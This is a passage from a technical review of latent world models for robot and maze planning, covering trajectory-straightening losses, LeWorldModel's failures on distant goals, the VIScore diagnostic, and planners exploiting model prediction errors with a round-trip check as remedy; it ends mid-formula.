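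Encoders that produce a grid did very badly without straightening, so Wang and colleagues trained the versions without it at a tenth of the usual learning rate, which improved them. This makes the comparison fairer to the baseline, but it means that the two versions differed in learning rate as well as in the straightening loss.

On Push-T, straightening did not help when the projector compressed all the DINOv2 patches into a single vector. Open-loop success was 2% with and without it, and success with replanning was 9% with straightening and 11% without. Straightening did help a ResNet that also produced a single vector, raising open-loop success from 40% to 59%. The projector may have discarded details about the block that straightening could not recover.

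### Gradient descent against the cross-entropy method

Straightening also changed how gradient descent compares with CEM. Wang and colleagues ran CEM with 200 candidates in each of ten rounds, which took about ten times as long as gradient descent. These are the open-loop results with projected patches:

| Planner | Straightening | Wall | UMaze | Medium | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | no | 80% | 44% | 72% | 70% |
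| Gradient descent | yes | 91% | 94% | 83% | 77% |
| CEM | no | 92% | 75% | 93% | 71% |
| CEM | yes | 100% | 94% | 87% | 80% |

On UMaze, straightening closed the gap between gradient descent and CEM. CEM improved on three of the four tasks, but its success on the Medium maze fell from 93% to 87%, contrary to Wang and colleagues' statement that straightening consistently improves both planners. CEM's gains on the other three tasks show that straightening does more than help gradient descent avoid local minima. More accurate predictions or more meaningful distances would help both planners.

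### Goals 50 steps away

Wang and colleagues also tested goals 50 simulator steps away, on the Medium maze and Push-T. They left out Wall and UMaze because 50 steps of random movement there often end close to the start.

On the Medium maze, straightening raised success with replanning from 48% to 99% for the ResNet and from 72% to 88% for projected patches. On Push-T, success with replanning hardly changed, going from 29% to 33% for the ResNet and from 27% to 24% for projected patches.

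One of the failures shown on Push-T suggests why. The imagined rollout no longer matched the block's real movement, so a better-shaped cost function could only help the planner find the best plan under a wrong prediction. In the maze, the agent moves only itself, but in Push-T the pusher also moves a block, whose response changes abruptly on contact.

The shape of the cost still mattered a little. The aggregation head gives a smoother distance signal over long ranges, so Wang and colleagues added the distance to the goal, measured in the head's output, to the usual cost with a weight of 0.1. With projected patches and replanning, this raised success on Push-T from 24% to 33%.

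### Straight paths and short steps

A simpler way to regularise latent trajectories is to penalise the length of each step:

L_smooth = average of ‖z(t+1) − z(t)‖².

This is often called a smoothness penalty, although it does not measure the predictor's Lipschitz constant. Shrinking the latent space also lowers the penalty. Halving every latent coordinate cuts it to a quarter without changing the path's shape. A strong enough penalty makes different states collapse to similar latent values.

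Wang and colleagues compared this penalty with straightening on Push-T, using projected patches and open-loop gradient descent. The smoothness penalty did not help at any weight, and larger weights generally made results worse. The same was true of a contrastive loss that pulls together frames close in time and pushes apart distant ones. That loss can separate two neighbouring positions in latent space just because a wandering agent took a long time to get from one to the other.

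The results are consistent with those for Embed to Control, where a slowness penalty also failed to make control possible. But this comparison covers only Push-T, the task where straightening helped least with projected patches, so it does not show how a smoothness penalty would perform in the mazes.

### Letting actions cause turns

The straightening loss penalises every turn, even if the agent meant to turn. If an agent moves right and then up, the two latent steps should be at right angles in any faithful map of the room, but the loss is 1. Fu and Ning correct this with control-geometry straightening, which compares the angles between latent steps with the angles between the actions that caused them:

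L_CGS = average of [cos(d(t), d(s)) − cos(a(t), a(s))]²,

taken over all pairs of transitions in a window of three. The actions "right" and "up" have a cosine of 0, so latent steps at right angles now cost nothing. If the agent repeats an action, the loss for that pair is the square of the ordinary straightening loss.

For linear dynamics, Fu and Ning assume that states and actions vary in all directions in the data, and that actions and latent steps each have a fixed length. The loss is then zero only if A is the identity and actions of equal size move the latent state equally far, regardless of the action's direction. The second condition makes κ(B) equal to 1, whereas the original straightening loss does not control it.

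They trained LeWorldModel in three versions: unchanged, with the original straightening loss, and with their own. Besides CEM and gradient descent, they used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages all the candidate action sequences and gives cheaper ones more weight. Both sampling planners had 128 candidates and 30 rounds. Each cell gives the success rates of the three versions in that order, in per cent:

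| Planner | Push-T | OGBench-Cube | Two-Room | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 89 / 87 / 92 | 63 / 73 / 77 | 77 / 97 / 95 | 83 / 81 / 81 |
| MPPI | 64 / 65 / 77 | 59 / 75 / 79 | 92 / 97 / 97 | 65 / 64 / 67 |
| Gradient descent | 85 / 83 / 89 | 59 / 65 / 71 | 41 / 65 / 71 | 77 / 81 / 82 |

Both losses help on OGBench-Cube and Two-Room. The new loss has its clearest advantage over the original on Push-T with MPPI, at about 13 percentage points. Most other differences between them are small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from one trained model and 150 attempts.

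On OGBench-Cube, Fu and Ning matched only one part of the action, the gripper's commanded movement, and only while the robot was grasping, because this movement determines where the cube goes. Matching the full action also worked, but choosing the right part may take some knowledge of the task.

On Reacher, the angle between two actions poorly predicts the angle between their effects. The actions are torques at the joints, and the same torque moves the fingertip in different directions depending on how the arm is bent. Fu and Ning found that the action alone predicted none of the variation in the fingertip's movement, while the action and the arm's state together predicted 98%. On Push-T, the action alone predicted 99.9% of the variation in the pusher's movement.

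They then replaced the torques in the loss with measured changes in the joint angles and gave the planner a short history of images and actions. Gradient descent succeeded in 93% of attempts on Reacher, compared with 89% for the version that matched torques and 81% for unchanged LeWorldModel with the same history. The new loss requires joint measurements during training, which a dataset of images and actions may not include.

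### A second test of the original method

Fu and Ning also repeated the original comparison with projected DINOv2 patches. On UMaze, gradient descent succeeded in 94% of attempts without straightening and 96% with it, compared with 44% and 94% in the original tests. Fu and Ning's agent could replan once, which explains some of the difference, but in the original tests planning without straightening reached only 81% even with replanning every five steps, so the size of the original gain may depend on details of training and planning. On the other three tasks, the change in success rate ranged from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 6.

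With DINOv2's single summary vector, straightening lowered success on Push-T from 63% to 47% with CEM, from 47% to 29% with MPPI and from 46% to 34% with gradient descent. The new loss raised success to 67%, 57% and 57%, respectively. Penalising turns that the actions cause may be especially harmful when one vector has to describe both the pusher and the block.

Fu and Ning also compared planning with imitation, training a small network to output the recorded actions given the current latent state and the goal. On OGBench-Cube, the network's plans succeeded in every attempt, both with unchanged LeWorldModel and with control-geometry straightening. When CEM started from these plans and searched for better-scoring ones with 128 candidates, success fell to 90% for unchanged LeWorldModel and 96% with straightening. On Push-T, the same search raised success from 85% to 92% for unchanged LeWorldModel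 and from 88% to 96% with straightening.

Copying has an advantage in these tests because the starts and goals come from recorded trajectories. But the drop on OGBench-Cube still shows that a plan with a lower predicted cost can be worse than the one it replaces. Straightening reduced the drop but did not eliminate it, and neither straightening loss penalizes plans for moving away from actions that the data support.

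## LeWorldModel and the failure to reach distant goals

LeWorldModel, the model to which Fu and Ning added their straightening losses, reaches most goals that are 25 simulator steps away but misses most that are 50 to 100 steps away. On Two-Room, the main cause is the latent goal cost, which barely changes as the agent approaches a distant goal. Prediction errors grow with the length of the rollout, but the predictor stays accurate for long enough on this task.

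### A world model with two training terms

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues released *LeWorldModel* in March 2026 to simplify the training of JEPAs. The model has about 15 million parameters. Its encoder turns an image into 192 numbers, and its predictor takes up to three recent latent states and a block of five actions, one for each simulator step the prediction covers.

Training minimises

L = ‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖² + λ·SIGReg(Z),

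where Z is a batch of latent states and λ is 0.1. The first term alone would let the encoder collapse. The second, the sketched isotropic Gaussian regularizer (SIGReg), measures how far the latent states depart from an isotropic Gaussian distribution, in which every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others.

1. Draw 1,024 random directions in latent space.
2. Project all latent states in the batch onto each direction, which gives one list of numbers per direction.
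3. Compare each list with a standard normal distribution, using a statistic that is zero when the two match.
4. Average the results.

By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution whose one-dimensional projections are all standard normal must be an isotropic Gaussian. If the encoder collapsed, its embeddings would project to a single point in every direction and incur a large penalty.

LeWorldModel has only one loss weight to tune, λ, while PLDM has six. It trains on one GPU in a few hours. Because it encodes each image as a single vector, it plans in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM. Its performance still depends on some details of the predictor. On Push-T, success fell from 96% to 78% without dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of the predictor's units during training, and to 87% with a larger predictor.

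Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, list these published success rates for goals 25 steps away:

| Model | Push-T | Reacher | OGBench-Cube | Two-Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 96% | 86% | 74% | 87% |
| DINO-WM | 74% | 79% | 86% | 100% |
| PLDM | 78% | 78% | 65% | 97% |

Maes and colleagues also report 92% for DINO-WM on Push-T in a comparison of repeated training runs, so the table may understate its performance. When Wu and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on three new random selections of starts and goals, it scored 91% on Push-T, 82% on Reacher and 90% on Two-Room.

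LeWorldModel compares worst with the other two models on Two-Room, the simplest of the four tasks. Maes and colleagues suggest that such simple images may not vary enough to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian. But the latent state does contain the agent's position. A linear probe, a linear formula fitted to read a physical quantity from the latent state, recovered the position with a correlation of 0.996 for both LeWorldModel and PLDM. The correlation was only 0.824 for DINO-WM, which reached every goal. Maes and colleagues therefore suspected that the predictor or the planning procedure caused LeWorldModel's weaker result.

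Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's latent trajectories on Push-T became straighter during training, although no training term rewards this. The trajectories ended up straighter than PLDM's, even though PLDM penalises the length of each latent step. They suggest that SIGReg leaves the encoder free to straighten paths because it treats each time step separately. Fu and Ning found that trajectories were much less straight on Two-Room, so the effect depends on the task.

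### Success falls as goals move away

The planner uses five predictions, which cover 25 simulator steps. Wu and colleagues moved the Push-T goals further along the expert trajectories and allowed the planner twice as many steps as the expert took. The first column of results uses the usual selection of starts and goals, and the second averages the results from the three new selections.

| Goal distance | Usual selection | New selections |
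|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 96% | 91% |
| 50 steps | 57% | 44% |
| 75 steps | 19% | 21% |

DINO-WM fell in a similar way, from 84% to 17%. A hierarchical version of DINO-WM still reached 61% of goals at 75 steps.

Singh (2026), an independent researcher, rewrote LeWorldModel from its published description and code and tested it on Two-Room. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* reports that this version reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away, even with 150 steps to get there. With the weights that Maes and colleagues had released, the model reached 84% and 14%.

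The published 87% result is for Two-Room goals 25 steps away. Singh quotes a version of the LeWorldModel paper's appendix that places the goals 100 steps away, but another version gives 25 steps and a budget of 50, which matches the released code.

The distant goals also come from an unusual set of episodes. Recorded episodes have at most 101 frames, so only full-length episodes contain a goal 100 steps after the start. In nearly all of these 6,056 episodes, the policy that collected the data had failed to reach its own target. In a separate test with 220 of them, a simple controller that knew the true positions and the location of the door still reached every distant goal within the step limit.

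More accurate prediction did not help at the longer distance. The next table compares three checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights). It gives each checkpoint's one-step error as a fraction of the error from predicting no change.

| Checkpoint | One-step error | Goals at 25 steps | Goals at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 26% |
| Released weights | 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
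| An earlier model of Singh's | 0.829 | 78% | 80% |

At 25 steps, the more accurate models succeed more often, although each figure comes from 50 attempts and the differences could be due to chance. At 100 steps, the least accurate model succeeds far more often than the others. Its accuracy was poor because a data-handling mistake gave the predictor only one of the five actions that the agent executed between images, which was too little information to predict where the agent would end up. With all five actions, and with images and actions scaled as in the released code, the prediction loss fell 36-fold, but planning over long distances became much worse.

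The figures support only the conclusion that one-step error does not predict success at 100 steps. Singh later made the stronger claim that more accurate models succeed less often at long range. The released weights contradict this, because they have the middle error and the lowest success.

### Where the latent goal cost goes wrong

In a follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), Singh tested the parts of the planning loop separately, starting with the predictor. Singh rolled it out on held-out recordings, using the recorded actions, and compared its error with that of the no-change forecast. The predictor's error was 0.09 times the forecast's after 25 simulator steps and 0.19 times after 75. The planner looks at most 25 steps ahead, so the predictor was still informative at three times the planner's maximum range.

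The second test evaluated the cost without a predictor or planner. Singh placed the agent at different positions, encoded the images, and compared the latent distance between each pair of images with the true distance between the agent's positions. For scale, an attempt counts as successful if the agent stops within 16 units of the goal.

| True distance | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
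| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

As the agent's distance from the goal increases, latent distance rises quickly at first, levels off at about 80 units and falls slightly beyond 120. The agent typically moves 13 units per prediction, so a plan of five predictions covers at most about 67 units. If the goal is 50 units away, a good plan brings the agent within 20 units and lowers the squared latent distance by about 35%. If the goal is 125 units away, an equally good plan ends 58 units from it and lowers the squared latent distance by only about 9%. Differences between individual images can easily hide such a small gain. Beyond 120 units, the planner may score a move away from the goal as an improvement.

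The failures fit this explanation. Singh's corrected model reached all goals less than 60 units from the start, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of its 37 failures, the agent finished further from the goal than it started.

The released weights have the same fault, with a correlation of 0.39 between latent and true distance, compared with 0.43 for Singh's model. Singh also ranked four checkpoints by how well latent distance preserved the order of true distances. Their success rates at 100 steps (80%, 66%, 26% and 14%) followed the same order. This match is suggestive at most, because four checkpoints would fall into a given order by chance one time in 24, and the two best both came from the faulty data handling.

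Singh does not explain why latent distance levels off, but the level it reaches suggests that the Gaussian penalty contributes. Two independent draws from an isotropic Gaussian in 192 dimensions lie about √(2·192) = 19.6 apart, and the standard deviation of that distance is about 1. An encoder that met SIGReg's target exactly would therefore put almost all pairs of unrelated images at about the same latent distance, however far apart the agent's positions were. The penalty cannot be the only cause, because Singh's earlier models were also trained with it. But the corrected model came closer to the target than one of those earlier models, whose latent distance kept rising beyond 80 units. The corrected model used the equivalent of 68 of its 192 dimensions, while the earlier one used 19.

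### Changing only the cost

The position is still present in the latent state. A linear probe recovered it with an average error of 1.7 units. Singh therefore left the encoder and predictor unchanged and gave the planner two new costs:

- The first reads the position from the predicted latent state and from the encoded goal, and uses the straight-line distance between them.
- The second is a small network that estimates how many steps separate two latent states. It learns from pairs of images in the same recording, whose separation in time is known, and needs no measured positions.

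| Cost | Singh's model, 25 steps | Singh's model, 100 steps | Released weights, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 94% | 26% | 14% |
| Decoded position | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| Estimated steps | 98% | 98% | 34% |

This is the best evidence for the diagnosis, because nothing else changed. The rollout test used recorded actions, and a predictor can be accurate for those but wrong for actions that a planner selects. With a better cost, the planner succeeded 98% of the time using the same predictor, so the predictor must have been accurate enough for many of the selected actions too. The estimated-steps cost also improved speed. When given only 50 steps to reach goals 100 steps away, Singh's model succeeded in 92% of attempts with this cost, compared with 20% with latent distance.

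The estimated-steps cost did badly on the released weights because it was applied to predicted latent states, which differ from encoded ones. When it was trained only on encoded images, its average error on these weights was 10.4 steps for encoded states and 18.0 for predicted ones. Training it on predicted states as well reduced the error for predicted states to 8.2 steps, and the 34% in the table includes this correction. Linear decoding was more robust than the estimated-steps cost when the predictor was less accurate.

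Singh concludes that a cost should measure reachability, or how many steps the agent needs to reach the goal, instead of proximity. For pairs of positions the same straight-line distance apart, the estimated-steps cost was on average 24% higher when the wall separated them, while squared latent distance was 4% lower. Li, Wang and Liu had argued for reachability-based costs on general grounds earlier in 2026.

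The results support this conclusion less firmly than they support the diagnosis. The gap between 88% and 98% is five attempts out of 50, which could be chance, and the order reverses on the released weights. Singh's first paper also found that the wall did not cause the corrected model's failures. With distances matched, the model reached 15% of distant goals in the same room and 21% of those in the other room. An earlier model had shown a large difference, 79% against 40%, which shrank when Singh corrected the scale of the actions given to the model. On this task, a cost that keeps rising with distance brought most of the improvement, and accounting for the wall added little at best.

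All these results come from one small simulated task and one training run per model. Fitting the probe that decodes positions also requires measured positions.

### Low prediction error is not the planner's objective

Lambert, Amos and colleagues called the general problem objective mismatch in 2020. Researchers train a model to predict accurately but use it to choose actions, and the most accurate model may not lead to the best actions. A prediction loss averages over all recorded transitions, whereas planning requires only that the model rank the compared action sequences correctly. If a predictor adds the same error to the outcome of every sequence, its loss can be high while the ranking stays almost the same. A much smaller error can reverse the ranking of two sequences with similar outcomes.

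LeWorldModel's failure on Two-Room is a less familiar form of the mismatch. Even if the predictor is right about every outcome, the planner can choose the wrong one because latent distance ranks the outcomes wrongly. No measurement of prediction error would reveal this, but Singh's comparison of latent and true distances does. The comparison requires no planning, though it does need a simulator or measured positions.

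### Straightness as a predictor of success

LeWorldModel's results on OGBench-Cube are a counterexample to the idea that straighter latent trajectories improve planning by making latent distance a better guide. Wu and colleagues tested whether straighter models plan better on many more models while developing VIScore, a diagnostic that multiplies three factors.

Veracity is a score between 0 and 1 for whether rollouts are accurate enough for the task. It equals erf(d/(2√2·σ)), where erf is the error function, σ is the typical error after five predictions, and d is the latent distance that corresponds to the task's tolerance, such as 16 pixels on Two-Room. Veracity is 0.68 if σ is half of d, and 0.38 if they are equal.

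Influence measures whether different actions lead to distinguishable outcomes. It starts from a quantity known as empowerment,

m = ½·log det(I + E⁻¹S),

where S is the covariance of the predicted outcomes when the actions vary and E is the covariance of the prediction errors. In one dimension, if the outcomes vary eight times as much as the errors, m = ½·ln 9 = 1.1. Influence is m/82, with a maximum of 1, because Wu and colleagues found that more empowerment than a task needs hardly improves planning.

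Sobriety measures how rarely a search finds actions that only seem better than recorded ones. For each of 64 recorded action sequences, Wu and colleagues set the goal to the latent state that the sequence actually led to. A perfect predictor would give the recorded actions a cost of zero, so no search could find a lower one. Sobriety is the share of cases in which a short CEM search fails to find actions with a lower predicted cost than the recorded ones.

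A model with a veracity of 0.68, an influence of 0.5 and a sobriety of 0.75 has a VIScore of 0.26. The score is the product of the three factors, so high values in two cannot offset a very low value in the third.

Wu and colleagues compared VIScore with straightness, physical-state probing and empowerment on 103 checkpoints from 33 training runs, none of which they had used to design the score. The table gives Spearman rank correlations with planning success, where 1 means a measure ranks the checkpoints in the same order as their success rates and −1 means the reverse. The last column pools all three tasks.

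| Measure | Push-T | Reacher | Two-Room | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightness | 0.38 | −0.81 | −0.74 | −0.08 |
| Probing | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Empowerment | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| VIScore | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

On Reacher and Two-Room, checkpoints with straighter latent trajectories planned worse. Empowerment did about as well as VIScore within each task, so VIScore's main advantage is that its values are comparable across tasks. On 23 checkpoints trained with four other methods, the pooled correlation was 0.75 for VIScore, 0.32 for probing and 0.22 for straightness.

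These correlations are compatible with the gains from straightening, because a straightening loss can improve a given model even though straightness is a poor way to choose between models. Fu and Ning changed one training term of LeWorldModel and kept the rest. The checkpoints of Wu and colleagues also differ in training time, batch size and regularizer, and any of these can change straightness and success in opposite directions.

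VIScore has its own gaps. Wu and colleagues excluded OGBench-Cube from the pooled results because success there depends on whether the gripper closes on the cube, an abrupt event that none of the three factors measures. In their development data, the correlation on that task was −0.29, although success rates varied too little to rank the checkpoints reliably. All three factors also cover only five predictions ahead, so a high VIScore does not rule out a latent distance that levels off for distant goals.

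### Planning with a perfect predictor

A cost function can fail at long range even when it uses true distances and the predictor makes no errors. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) showed this in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* on sixteen robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. They trained predictors on five frozen, pretrained image and video encoders, so they did not test LeWorldModel.

They first measured how far ahead a model can rank actions. At points along a successful demonstration, they compared the expert's next actions with 100 random sequences. The model rolled out each sequence for five control steps, and the sequence was scored by how close any predicted state came to a target, the state the expert reached a given number of steps later. They defined the plannable range as the largest target distance at which, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences beat the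 expert's. It was between five and ten steps for all five encoders, while the demonstrations took 16 to 53 steps.

An 81-fold larger predictor made better predictions but did not extend the range over which the model could rank actions reliably. For the best encoder, training on five-step rather than one-step rollouts extended that range from five steps to ten, but training on rollouts of up to twenty steps did not extend it further. Rolling out all the way to the target let the model rank actions reliably at twenty steps, the furthest target in that test.

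Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself and scored plans by the true distances of the hand and objects from their targets. With five-step rollouts, success fell from 92% for targets five steps ahead to 41% for targets twenty steps ahead. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so better prediction could hardly have raised success at that distance.

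The arm may first have to move away from its target, for example to get around an object, and a short rollout ends before the detour brings it closer. The same limit explains why Singh's decoded positions worked well on Two-Room, where moving closer is usually right, while true positions were not enough on Meta-World. A cost function that estimated the remaining steps might solve both problems, but Alrasheed and colleagues did not test one.

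They tested longer rollouts and nearer targets, with 320 attempts per setting. The target was an image of the completed task in every row except the last.

| Planning method | Success |
|---|---|
| 5-step rollout, no new observations | 23% |
| 30-step rollout, no new observations | 36% |
| 5-step rollout, replanning after every step | 30% |
| 30-step rollout, replanning, same computation | 47% |
| 30-step rollout, replanning, six times the computation | 52% |
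| 5-step rollout, replanning, subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

Replanning alone raised the five-step planner's success rate by only 7 percentage points, because a new observation corrects the starting state but does not bring the target any closer. Subgoals more than doubled its success rate, but they came from an expert's solution of the same episode, which an agent facing a new task would not have.

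Alrasheed and colleagues also used the world model to choose among eight action sequences proposed by π₀, a robot policy that maps images and instructions directly to actions. With the same kind of subgoals, this raised the policy's success on the sixteen tasks from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, because choosing the best of eight proposals does not help when all eight are poor.

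## Plans that exploit the model's errors

Latent distance is often a good enough cost for a nearby goal, but a planner can still choose a bad plan because the model underestimates that plan's cost. This problem, called model exploitation, can get worse the longer the search runs.

### Why optimization finds errors

Suppose 300 plans all have a true cost of 1, and the model predicts that cost with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of 300 such errors lies about 2.9 standard deviations below the mean, so the best-looking plan has a predicted cost of about 0.71, although it is no better than the rest. With 9,000 plans, as many as CEM usually evaluates, the lowest prediction would be about 0.62.

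If a plan with a true cost of 0.8 is added to a set of worse plans, the planner should choose it. But the added plan has the lowest predicted cost only about one time in five among 300 worse plans, and about one time in 25 among 9,000. Adding candidates can therefore make the planner's choice worse.

Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Search or Scoring?* that the highest-scoring of N equally good plans looks better than it is by about σ√(2·log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. For the 300 plans this gives 0.34, slightly more than the exact value of 0.29. The formula assumes independent errors, so it is only a guide for CEM, which violates this assumption by drawing new candidates around those that already looked good.

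Researchers observed the problem in learned models long before the current latent planners. Ha and Schmidhuber reported it in 2018, and in 2019 Rinu Boney and colleagues showed a case in which a plan's true return fell during the search while its predicted return stayed high.

### A search that loses problems it had solved

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often plans exploit the errors of released latent world models. The "adversarial example" in the title is an image optimized until a classifier is confident that it shows, for example, a cat, although it looks nothing like one.

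Most benchmarks execute only the final plan. Tian and colleagues executed CEM's current plan in the simulator after every iteration, always from the same start and without replanning. They compared the predicted cost with the true cost, which they computed from the resulting simulator image.

With DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems, success peaked at 56% after 11 search iterations, then fell to 39% after 30, the usual number, and to 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost rose after iteration 11. With LeWorldModel, success fell from 68% to 64% on OGBench-Cube and from 80% to 77% on Two-Room. The search lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks.

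Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from single iterations of the search on Wall. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, compared with only 44% at iteration 20. This fits the worked example, in which errors determine which plan is chosen once the remaining plans are about equally good.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to do so when executed. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems that its final plan fails, counting only problems that its plan from at least one iteration solved. CEM on Wall found a successful plan at some iteration for 122 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%. The thirteen combinations in the table include the sampling planner MPPI and the JEPA-WM model that Terver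 and colleagues released.

| World model | Task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Lost by the end | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | OGBench-Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | OGBench-Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% |
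| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | Two-Room | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel | Two-Room | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Exploitation is therefore common but not universal. A rate of a few per cent could also come from plans that end at the edge of the success tolerance and happen to fall outside it in the last iteration.

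### Why simple filters miss these plans

Some adversarial plans use larger actions than any in the training data. Clipping every action to the recorded range can prevent these plans, but the planner can still combine actions within that range into a sequence that the model mispredicts. On Wall, clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised success from 39% to 52%. On Two-Room, it lowered the adversarial rate from 7% to 1%, but success also fell, from 77% to 70%. On OGBench-Cube, where only 3% of the actions were outside the range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16% and success fell from 64% to 61%.

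Novelty scores, which measure how far a predicted trajectory lies from the training data, do little better. Tian and colleagues measured the AUROC of several such scores, which is the probability that a score is higher for a random failing plan than for a random successful one. An AUROC of 1 means the score separates failing from successful plans perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Wall | OGBench-Cube |
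|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the recorded range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The scores fail because the planner has already optimized the predicted trajectory to end at the goal, which is a familiar scene. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and 95% of those on OGBench-Cube, the predicted final scene was as close to the training data as a real image, although the actions did not lead to that scene.

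### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues therefore compare the actions with the predicted movement. Their round-trip check works as follows:

1. Before planning, train a small inverse-dynamics network on pairs of encoded real images. Its output is the sum of the five actions that the agent executed between the two images.
2. During planning, roll out each candidate and apply the network to each pair of successive predicted latent states.
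3. Compute r, the average squared difference between the sums that the network reads back and the sums in the plan.
4. Add r to the predicted cost ĉ: new cost = ĉ + β·(s_c/s_r)·r. Here s_c and s_r are the standard deviations of ĉ and r over the current candidates, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the moves in a plan add up to 10 units to the right, but the predicted states look like a move of 5. The squared difference is 25, which counts against the plan even if its predicted final state matches the goal exactly.

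The check uses the sum of the actions because two latent states aren't enough to determine the separate actions. Moving 2 units and then 3 leads to the same place as moving 3 and then 2. ACID, an earlier 2026 method by Seo, Kim and Kwak, infers each action separately. When Tian and colleagues tried this on Two-Room, the network did no better than guessing the average action, but it explained 96% of the variation in the sums.

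The check can work without identifying adversarial plans, as long as it penalizes them more than competing good plans, by enough to outweigh the model's error. A wrong prediction could still pass if the predicted movement agrees with the actions, for example if the model predicts that the agent moves through a wall at normal speed.

These are CEM's success rates without and with the check:

| Task | No replanning | No replanning, with check | Replanning | Replanning, with check |
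|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 39% | 76% | 88% | 89% |
| OGBench-Cube | 64% | 79% | 70% | 81% |
| Two-Room | 77% | 81% | 85% | 87% |

On Wall, the gain disappears with replanning because the released protocol stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate. Users of that protocol would therefore not see the fall to 39%, which occurs only in longer searches. On OGBench-Cube, where the protocol runs all 30 iterations, the gain remains.

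The check also raised MPPI's success on Wall from 56% to 94% with JEPA-WM and from 24% to 55% with DINO-WM. On Reacher, where the actions are torques whose effects do not simply add up, success rose only from 37% to 41%.

The check brought no significant gain where the adversarial rate was already low, and success was sometimes lower with it. Success fell from 67% to 52% with JEPA-WM on Push-T and from 100% to 92% with DINO-WM on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems and leaving the planner unchanged if the rate is low.

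The network has at most 4.3% as many parameters as the predictor. It trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for OGBench-Cube, and added 0.2% and 3.1% to their planning times. Stopping CEM at its best iteration reached only 56% on Wall, and tripling the number of candidates reached 45%. An uncertainty penalty based on disagreement among five predictors reached 61%.

### Wrong labels in the Wall data

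Planners exploit a model's errors most dramatically when the model has learned from faulty data. In the Wall dataset, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it underestimates by half how far an action changes the position, although its validation loss looked normal. CEM exploits this error by choosing actions that are too large.

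Fine-tuning DINO-WM on corrected positions lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised success from 39% to 82%. On a smaller set of 50 problems, success was 84% after fine-tuning with the corrected labels and 42% after the same fine-tuning with the original labels, so the improvement came from the corrected labels rather than the additional training.

The check came close to this result without corrected labels, so it is useful even when nobody knows about the fault. But the fault explains the two highest adversarial rates, which makes them poor estimates of how often a planner exploits the errors of a model trained on clean data. It does not explain the rates of 16% and 17% on OGBench-Cube, which are probably more typical.

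### Training on perturbed transitions

Gradient descent can exploit model errors even where CEM does not. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured how much the cost after execution exceeded the predicted cost, using DINO-WM on 50 unseen PointMaze trajectories. The difference grew steadily during gradient descent but stayed close to zero for CEM. Tian and colleagues later found a consistent adversarial rate of 0% for CEM with DINO-WM on PointMaze, though results on Wall show that CEM is not safe in general.

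Agrawal and colleagues suggested two causes and tested one remedy for each. Gradient descent may drive the predictor into unfamiliar latent states, or the planning objective may have many poor local minima because training never required the predictor to respond smoothly to changes in the action.

For the first, they planned by gradient descent, executed the plans in the simulator and trained the predictor further on the real outcomes. For the second, they used adversarial training, which needs no simulator. It changes each recorded latent state and action slightly, in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the predictor to output the recorded next state anyway:

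minimise the average of max ‖P(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z(t+1)‖²,

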